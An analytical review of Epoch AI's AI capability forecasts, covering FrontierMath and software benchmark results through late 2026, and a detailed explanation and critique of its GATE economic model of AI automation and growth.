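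Epoch AI argued that developers had overfitted to earlier benchmarks too, and that AI had still become more capable as it solved them. Overfitting can be checked more directly on FrontierMath, because Epoch AI holds back some of the problems from OpenAI. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that in the three easier tiers, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of those held back. In Tier 4, the hardest, it solved 25% and 55% respectively. Neither difference was statistically significant. An earlier model, GPT-5 Pro, solved eight of the 48 Tier 4 problems over two runs, and five of those eight were among the 20 held back, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. These small samples give little sign that OpenAI's access inflated the scores.

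Errors in the benchmark were a bigger problem. In June 2026 Epoch AI released a new version of FrontierMath after finding errors in 42% of the problems. The extrapolation assumes that scores can reach 100%, which wrong answer keys make impossible, so it would tend to predict that scores will level off later than they actually do. Epoch AI had considered this in its appendix and expected little effect, since most scores were still well below the maximum.

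Even if benchmarks measure useful abilities, people may take years to start using those abilities. Epoch AI rated each field on reliability, cost, specialist data and how easily AI fits into existing work. It rated software well on all four. It rated molecular prediction poorly on reliability and data, because researchers need experiments both to check the predictions and to train better models. Epoch AI was unsure whether mathematicians would change how they work, and noted "little real-world success so far" in mathematics.

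Mathematicians have since adopted AI quickly. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that the share of mathematics preprints acknowledging AI use rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August, and that 6% credited AI with a substantial research contribution. Some of the increase may come from authors becoming more willing to disclose their use. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that near-daily AI use among the wider public had more than doubled. Adoption has been faster than the objection about slow adoption would suggest, though frequent use does not by itself show that output has increased.

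### Results by late 2026

The forecast was too cautious about mathematics. Epoch AI launched Tier 4 of FrontierMath in July 2025 with 50 problems, most of which professors and postdoctoral researchers had spent weeks developing. The best score at the time was about 5%. *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (henry, 2026), an article in the Chinese outlet QbitAI, reports that GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6% in September 2026 and solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and that Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. Epoch AI had once said on its website that AI might not solve some of these problems for decades. Jay Pantone, who wrote the last problem to be solved, said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts but that Astra's solution was close to his own.

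A sigmoid fitted to the 5% score from July 2025 and GPT-5.4 Pro's 38% from March 2026 reaches 97.6% in spring 2027, about seven months after Astra did. A fit to two points is crude, and the June 2026 corrections probably raised later models' scores. Still, the miss is small for a benchmark that went from nearly unsolved to saturated in 14 months.

The larger miss was in original research, which the method could not project at all. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* cites this as proof that AI can make highly significant contributions to mathematics on its own. Fortune (2026) reported that in July an Anthropic employee announced that AI had resolved the Jacobian conjecture, an algebra problem dating from 1939, and that mathematicians had verified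 the result by the next morning. Epoch AI had called autonomous proofs of substantial results plausible before 2030, and they arrived within a year of that forecast.

In October OpenAI released results on 372 open problems out of about 4,000 that it had given a model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model fully solved 63% of the 372 and proved special cases of another 27%. The results took an average of about three hours each of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computation, which cost $100 to $1,000 by the paper's very rough estimate. About 42% came with a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Epoch AI had expected that mathematicians would need such formal proofs to keep up with the many AI results.

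In a 2025 podcast about what AI might do by 2030, Sevilla and Yafah Edelman, Epoch AI's head of data and trends, came closer to what happened than the report did. Sevilla's most likely scenario was that AI would do most of the work on one famous problem in mathematics or physics, with some human guidance. Edelman would not have been very surprised if AI solved the Riemann hypothesis, a 19th-century conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. A proof found with AI's help followed in November 2026. Their informal judgement could take account of abilities that had not yet appeared on any benchmark.

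AI still fails on most hard open problems. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom tested five models on 68 unsolved Erdős problems that the mathematician Thomas Bloom had chosen for their interest and difficulty. With a budget of $300 per problem, the best model, GPT-6 Astra, solved two. Developers can make thousands of attempts and publish only the successes, so this fixed list gives a better idea of how likely a model is to solve a particular problem.

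Epoch AI's software projections look about right so far. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 solved 80.3% of SWE-bench Pro, which is newer than SWE-bench Verified and has longer and harder tasks, according to LeoDex's *Claude Fable 5 tops Epoch Index, dominates SWE-Bench Pro vs GPT-5.5*. So the best models have probably come close to solving SWE-bench Verified, as Epoch AI projected for 2026. Its projected date for RE-Bench is 2027. Lee found in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra set the record in mathematics but scored below Fable 5.1 in software.

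The biology projections will take longer to check, but events so far fit Epoch AI's forecast that few if any drugs on sale by 2030 will have benefited from the AI tools of 2025. In September 2026 Insilico Medicine gave the first patient a dose in a Phase 3 trial of rentosertib, a treatment for lung scarring that it found with AI. The company calls it the first Phase 3 trial of a drug from generative AI. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if all goes well, so late 2029 at the earliest. Even approval by 2030 would fit the forecast, because a drug that reached Phase 3 in 2026 must have been discovered with earlier tools.

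Epoch AI's forecast about weather prediction will be hard to score even in 2030, because Epoch AI expected better predictions of rare events but did not say how much better or by when.

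## GATE: simulating automation and economic growth

GATE, Epoch AI's 2025 economic model, simulates how much the economy would grow if people put AI systems to work, which benchmarks don't measure. It follows the world economy year by year from 2025. In the model, AI investment leads to automation, automation raises output, and output funds more AI investment. The model doesn't include wages, prices or competing companies.

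### From investment to automation

The simulated world starts by producing $110 trillion a year. Its output can go to consumption, to ordinary capital such as buildings and machines, or to AI (chips, chip research and software research). More chips and better software raise effective compute. Some of this compute trains larger models, which can automate more kinds of task, and the rest runs the models as "digital workers". Output then grows, leaving more to invest the following year.

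Better software makes every installed chip more useful, while better hardware benefits only new chips. The economist Ben Golub, in a review that Epoch AI published, praised this distinction as critical and said he knew of no earlier model that made it.

Two features slow the loop. Rapid expansion is expensive: by the paper's cost formula, adding as much compute in one year as the world already has costs ten times the normal price. Research also brings diminishing returns. Before any allowance for technical limits, software efficiency grows each year at the rate

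g = θ × S^(−φ) × R^λ

Here, S is the current level of software efficiency and R is yearly research spending. θ is a constant chosen to fit the formula to recent progress, φ sets how much harder improvements become as software gets better, and λ sets how much extra spending helps. The default λ is 0.14, so doubling the research budget raises the growth rate by only about 10%. Chip research follows the same formula. Progress slows further as efficiency approaches a ceiling, which by default is 10,000 times the 2025 level for software and 100,000 times for hardware.

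A single imagined decision-maker, whom economists call a social planner, makes every choice in this economy. The planner looks for the path of spending that gives the average person the most satisfaction from consumption over time. Satisfaction a year from now counts about 5% less than satisfaction today. Extra money matters less to richer people, so when consumption doubles, an extra dollar is worth only about 37% as much. In the default version, the planner knows exactly how much compute automation will take. A computer finds the best path by starting with a guess and adjusting it until further changes no longer improve it.

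*GATE* arranges all the tasks in the economy in order of how much compute AI needs to perform them, but does not specify which tasks come first. The share that AI can automate is

f = f₀ + (1 − f₀) × (log C − log C₀) / (log C₁ − log C₀)

- f₀ is the share already automated at the start, 10% by default.
- C is the effective compute of the largest training run, including a boost from inference.
- C₀ is the level at which new automation begins.
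- C₁ is the level at which AI can do every task, 10^36.5 FLOP by default.

The share of tasks automated stays at f₀ below C₀ and is 100% above C₁. Between them, each tenfold increase in compute automates the same additional share of tasks. The largest training run at the start of the simulation is 5e25 FLOP, 10.8 orders of magnitude below C₁. Epoch AI assumes that new automation happens over the last 55% of that distance, which puts C₀ near 10^30.6 FLOP.

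The inference boost accounts for a model's ability to handle harder tasks when it runs with more compute. Two orders of magnitude of extra inference compute can replace one order of magnitude of training compute. The limit is five orders of magnitude of extra inference compute, so C can be at most 10^2.5 times the compute of the training run.

The following figures are calculated from the paper's defaults and are not among Epoch AI's published results. The 2024 scaling analysis considered a training run of 2e29 FLOP, or 10^29.3, feasible by 2030. With the full inference boost and no algorithmic progress, a run of that size gives C = 10^31.8. That is 21% of the way from C₀ to C₁ in orders of magnitude, so f = 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.21 = 0.29, meaning AI could automate about 29% of tasks, up from 10%. If software efficiency also doubled every 16 months for five years, the share would be about 46%.

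Those tasks would take a lot of compute to automate at first. Without the boost, the run in the example would not reach C₀, so each newly automated task would need between 300 and 100,000 times its minimum inference compute. That minimum ranges from 10^15 FLOP per worker per year for the easiest task to 10^24 for the hardest. Epoch AI based the lower figure on software that reads printed characters and the upper figure on estimates of the human brain's processing power. At these minimums, the 10^28 FLOP a year initially available for inference could run ten trillion digital workers on the easiest task but only 10,000 on the hardest.

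### From automation to output

GATE combines human and digital workers with capital to produce gross world product, Y:

Y = A × L^(1−α−μ) × K^α × F^μ

L = (∫₀¹ xᵢ^ρ di)^(1/ρ)

- A is the general level of technology, which stays constant.
- K is capital other than AI hardware.
- F is a resource that nobody can produce more of, such as land.
- α and μ set how strongly output responds to K and F. Their defaults are 0.35 and 0, so land has no effect unless the user changes the setting.
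- L is effective labour, which combines the work done on all tasks.
- i is a task's position in the order of difficulty, from 0 to 1.
- xᵢ is the number of workers on task i. It includes digital workers if AI can do the task, and only humans if it can't.
- ρ sets how easily one task can make up for another. Its default is −0.65.

A negative ρ means that tasks complement each other, so the tasks that AI can't do hold back the whole economy. Economists call this a Baumol effect. Its strength depends partly on whether people can switch jobs. By default, GATE assumes that displaced workers move freely to the remaining tasks, but in the alternative setting they can't move at all.

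Suppose that AI labour becomes unlimited in a third of tasks while capital stays the same. This example, also calculated from the defaults, starts with workers spread evenly over all tasks. The automated tasks add almost nothing to the integral, because a huge number raised to a negative power is close to zero. If workers can't move, L rises by (3/2)^(1/0.65), or 1.87 times, and output by 1.87^0.65, or 1.5 times. If they can move to the remaining tasks, each of those gets 1.5 times as many workers, so L rises 2.8 times and output about 1.95 times.

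With 90% of tasks automated, the same calculation gives 10 times the original output if workers can't move and about 45 times if they can. Most of the gain therefore comes late, when few human bottlenecks remain.

### What the simulations project

According to the launch post for *GATE*, investment in computing may exceed 10% of gross world product, about 50 times the level when the post was published. In the model, even under conservative assumptions about research, the world gathers enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades. Projected growth during automation is 2 to 20 times the usual rate, or about 6% to 60% a year.

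The default run also assigns about 20% of world output to AI immediately, which the post calls unrealistic. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) puts the figure at 24%, or $25 trillion for 2025 alone. Actual capital spending on AI in 2026 is below 1% of world output. The planner spends so much because workers worldwide earn around $50 trillion a year, and AI would capture much of that value after full automation. Bringing full automation forward by even one year could therefore justify an enormous investment.

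Critics often cite GATE's projection of 23% world economic growth in 2027. Potlogea and Ho, who co-wrote GATE, confirm that the default settings produce this number but consider it extremely unlikely to come true. In their simulations, growth can exceed 20% once AI has automated 30% of tasks. Automating that share requires a training run of more than 2e29 effective FLOP under GATE's automation function, even with the full inference boost. The default simulation therefore probably reaches a scale by 2027 that the 2024 scaling analysis projected for around 2030, although effective FLOP also include gains from software.

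Epoch AI advises against reading GATE's projections precisely. They show what follows from a set of assumptions, and Epoch AI says in the model's documentation that they are not its own forecasts. It also warns there that the optimiser can fail for some settings, and advises users who get a strange result to change the settings slightly and see whether the result persists.

### Investors who know the future

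GATE's default planner knows that AI will eventually automate everything and collects all the benefits of research. Real investors are unsure that full automation will happen, and they share the benefits of research with competitors. Epoch AI built an optional add-on to address each difference. The first gives the planner several possible limits on automation, with a probability for each, and rules out the lower limits as AI passes them. The second reduces the returns that the planner expects from research.

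Potlogea and Ho found that the research add-on barely changed initial AI investment. When they also added a 50% chance that automation would stop at 30% of tasks, initial investment fell from 24% of world output to about 15%. The add-on may have had little effect because λ is so small that dividing research spending by ten, as they did, reduces the resulting growth in efficiency by only 28%.

In a further simulation, workers also could not change tasks. Growth still reached 12% a year when AI had automated 40% of tasks, and it passed 30%, a common threshold for "explosive" growth, around full automation. But the uncertainty add-on affects only what investors believe. In the simulation, automation always reaches the highest limit they consider possible. The result shows that cautious investors would not prevent explosive growth if full automation is possible, but it does not address the sceptics'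 main doubt, which is whether full automation is possible at all.

Golub pointed out that AI research can also cause harm that its developers don't pay for, such as political instability or the loss of control over weapons. The market might then provide more research than society wants, whereas the add-on assumes it provides too little. Golub suggested simulating taxes and subsidies on investment to study both cases.

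The economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin discussed the model on their podcast, in *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* (2025). Benzell wanted users to set the savings rate themselves, since governments influence it and automation would move income from workers to owners of capital, who may save differently. Benzell also noted that competing laboratories, unlike a single planner, duplicate each other's training runs, but guessed that dividing training compute among five laboratories might delay automation by only a year because compute grows so fast.

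### Robots, data and bottlenecks

GATE assumes that software alone can replace people in every task, including physical ones. Epoch AI acknowledges that AI would probably need equipment such as robots, but none of GATE's add-ons includes the cost of building them. A user can cap automation at, say, 80% of tasks, which excludes the remaining tasks entirely rather than making them slower or more expensive to automate.

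This omission is a strong reason to doubt the growth projected for the next few years. Benzell and Fradkin put the chance of 23% growth in 2027 at about one in a thousand, both before and after discussing the paper. Benzell reasoned that if AI could do a quarter of all work without new equipment, it would have to take over all of that work by 2027 to bring growth near 20%. Fradkin added that companies often spend years reorganising around a new technology before their output rises.

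The two hosts also objected to using one value of ρ for every pair of tasks, since nobody knows how well trimming a hedge can substitute for driving a bus. Golub was concerned that ρ never changes, because AI might at first make experienced staff more valuable by doing routine work, then later replace or supervise them. Users can choose a more negative ρ to strengthen the bottlenecks, but Potlogea and Ho report that even much stronger bottlenecks usually didn't prevent a large acceleration within five years. Users can't make ρ vary between industries or over time, and the model doesn't allow new human tasks to appear.

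GATE also leaves out data, which the paper says could make automation look too fast, especially for physical work, where examples are expensive to collect. The paper proposes adding data as a separate input in a later version. For now, users can only roughly account for data limits by raising C₁.

### Reasons growth could be faster

Some omissions bias the results downwards. Because A is constant in GATE, AI never invents a better medicine or a more efficient engine. It raises output by adding labour and enabling more investment. Fradkin gave the example of a warehouse where AI decides when to turn on the heating, which makes existing equipment more productive without replacing a worker. Epoch AI left such gains out partly because they can produce growth that accelerates without limit, which the planner's calculation can't handle.

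The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt made a related objection in Epoch AI's *Comments from Ryan*. Greenblatt thought that GATE in effect ignored superhuman AI, which might speed up research or find faster ways to build chip factories. Even GATE's 95th-percentile scenario was much slower than Greenblatt's median expectation. Greenblatt spent only about three hours on the review and skimmed some sections, but the model's equations support the main point, because research in GATE depends on how much money the planner spends, and better AI speeds it up only by making the world richer.

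Potlogea and Ho accept that GATE can't produce a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself without much growth in the wider economy. In GATE, software could improve by several orders of magnitude in a year only if the economy grew by more than 1,000%. According to the documentation, GATE is also unreliable near and after full automation. Training compute then falls to zero, because the model assigns no value to work beyond human ability.

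### The compute requirement

The date of automation depends heavily on C₁, which Epoch AI took from Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" report. Cotra used comparisons with the human brain and evolution to estimate the compute needed to train transformative AI. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) traces this approach back to earlier forecasters such as Hans Moravec, who in 1988 predicted human-level AI by 2010 and in 1999 moved the date to 2040.

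Epoch AI lets users choose any value from 10^33 to 10^41 FLOP. The 2 × 10^29 FLOP run in the first worked example could automate about 73% of tasks at the lowest value, but only the original 10% at the highest. Benzell still got 10% growth in 2030 with the most pessimistic settings the online version allowed, and complained that users couldn't simulate a future without a takeoff.

The starting point of automation is equally uncertain. When Fradkin lowered the setting from 55% to 40%, the growth surge moved from 2027 to 2028. Epoch AI ranks this number among the most important in the model but says it has only weak evidence for it.

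### Does GATE make explosive growth more likely?

Potlogea and Ho argue that the simulations should move people towards expecting a large acceleration in economic growth, though without much confidence. They base this on how often growth accelerates in GATE even with added bottlenecks. They contrast their view with the economist Daron Acemoglu's, who expects AI to raise US output by less than 2% over ten years. They also note that critics attack the model from both sides.

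Criticism from both sides does not show that the errors cancel out. All the simulations assume that enough compute lets AI replace human labour, so their agreement is not evidence for that assumption. The model's clearest conflict with present-day evidence is its initial investment, which is far above what anyone spends. Potlogea and Ho take this partly as a sign that the world invests too little, but admit that GATE may have flaws that investors can see. Their argument is stronger against people who accept full automation but still expect ordinary growth.

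Economists more broadly remain divided over explosive growth. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) describes work by Davidson, which finds that automated AI research would produce explosive growth only under demanding conditions, and work by Jones, which contrasts futures of explosive growth with futures in which bottlenecks limit growth. GATE's more secure contribution is to make such disagreements specific. Benzell and Fradkin thought it helped technologists and economists understand each other, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) credits it with connecting forecasts of AI capabilities to their economic effects.

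### Conflicting defaults and the missing follow-up

The paper's tables and text disagree on several default values. Epoch AI's current documentation mostly agrees with the tables:

| Setting | Paper's table | Paper's text | Current documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the compute distance over which new automation occurs | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Software efficiency ceiling, relative to 2025 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
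| λ for software research | 0.0625 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Initial yearly spending on software research | $5 billion | $10 billion | $5 billion |

Using 0.52 in the first worked example would lower the automated share from 29% to about 25%. The derivation in the text gives 0.55, so 0.52 is probably left over from an earlier draft.

A less visible conflict, over the ratio λ/φ for software, may matter more. The documentation gives 1.25, but the paper's φ of 0.32 and λ of 0.14 give 0.44. According to Epoch AI, progress can keep accelerating when the ratio stays above 1 and slows when it is below 1. The paper's φ appears to have been calculated from a λ of 0.4 and not adjusted when λ was reduced to 0.14. The documentation does not specify which φ the online model uses.

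The promised follow-up paper does not seem to have appeared. Potlogea and Ho's June 2025 newsletter article covers some of the same topics, but with only a handful of simulations. The documentation still lists an analysis of which settings matter most as future work. In its review of 2025, Epoch AI (2026) called GATE the most complete macroeconomic model of AI automation it knew of, and listed fitting the model to real-world data and producing realistic predictions as further work. Its plans for 2026 included a different interactive model, which would extrapolate trends in revenue and compute over the next few years.
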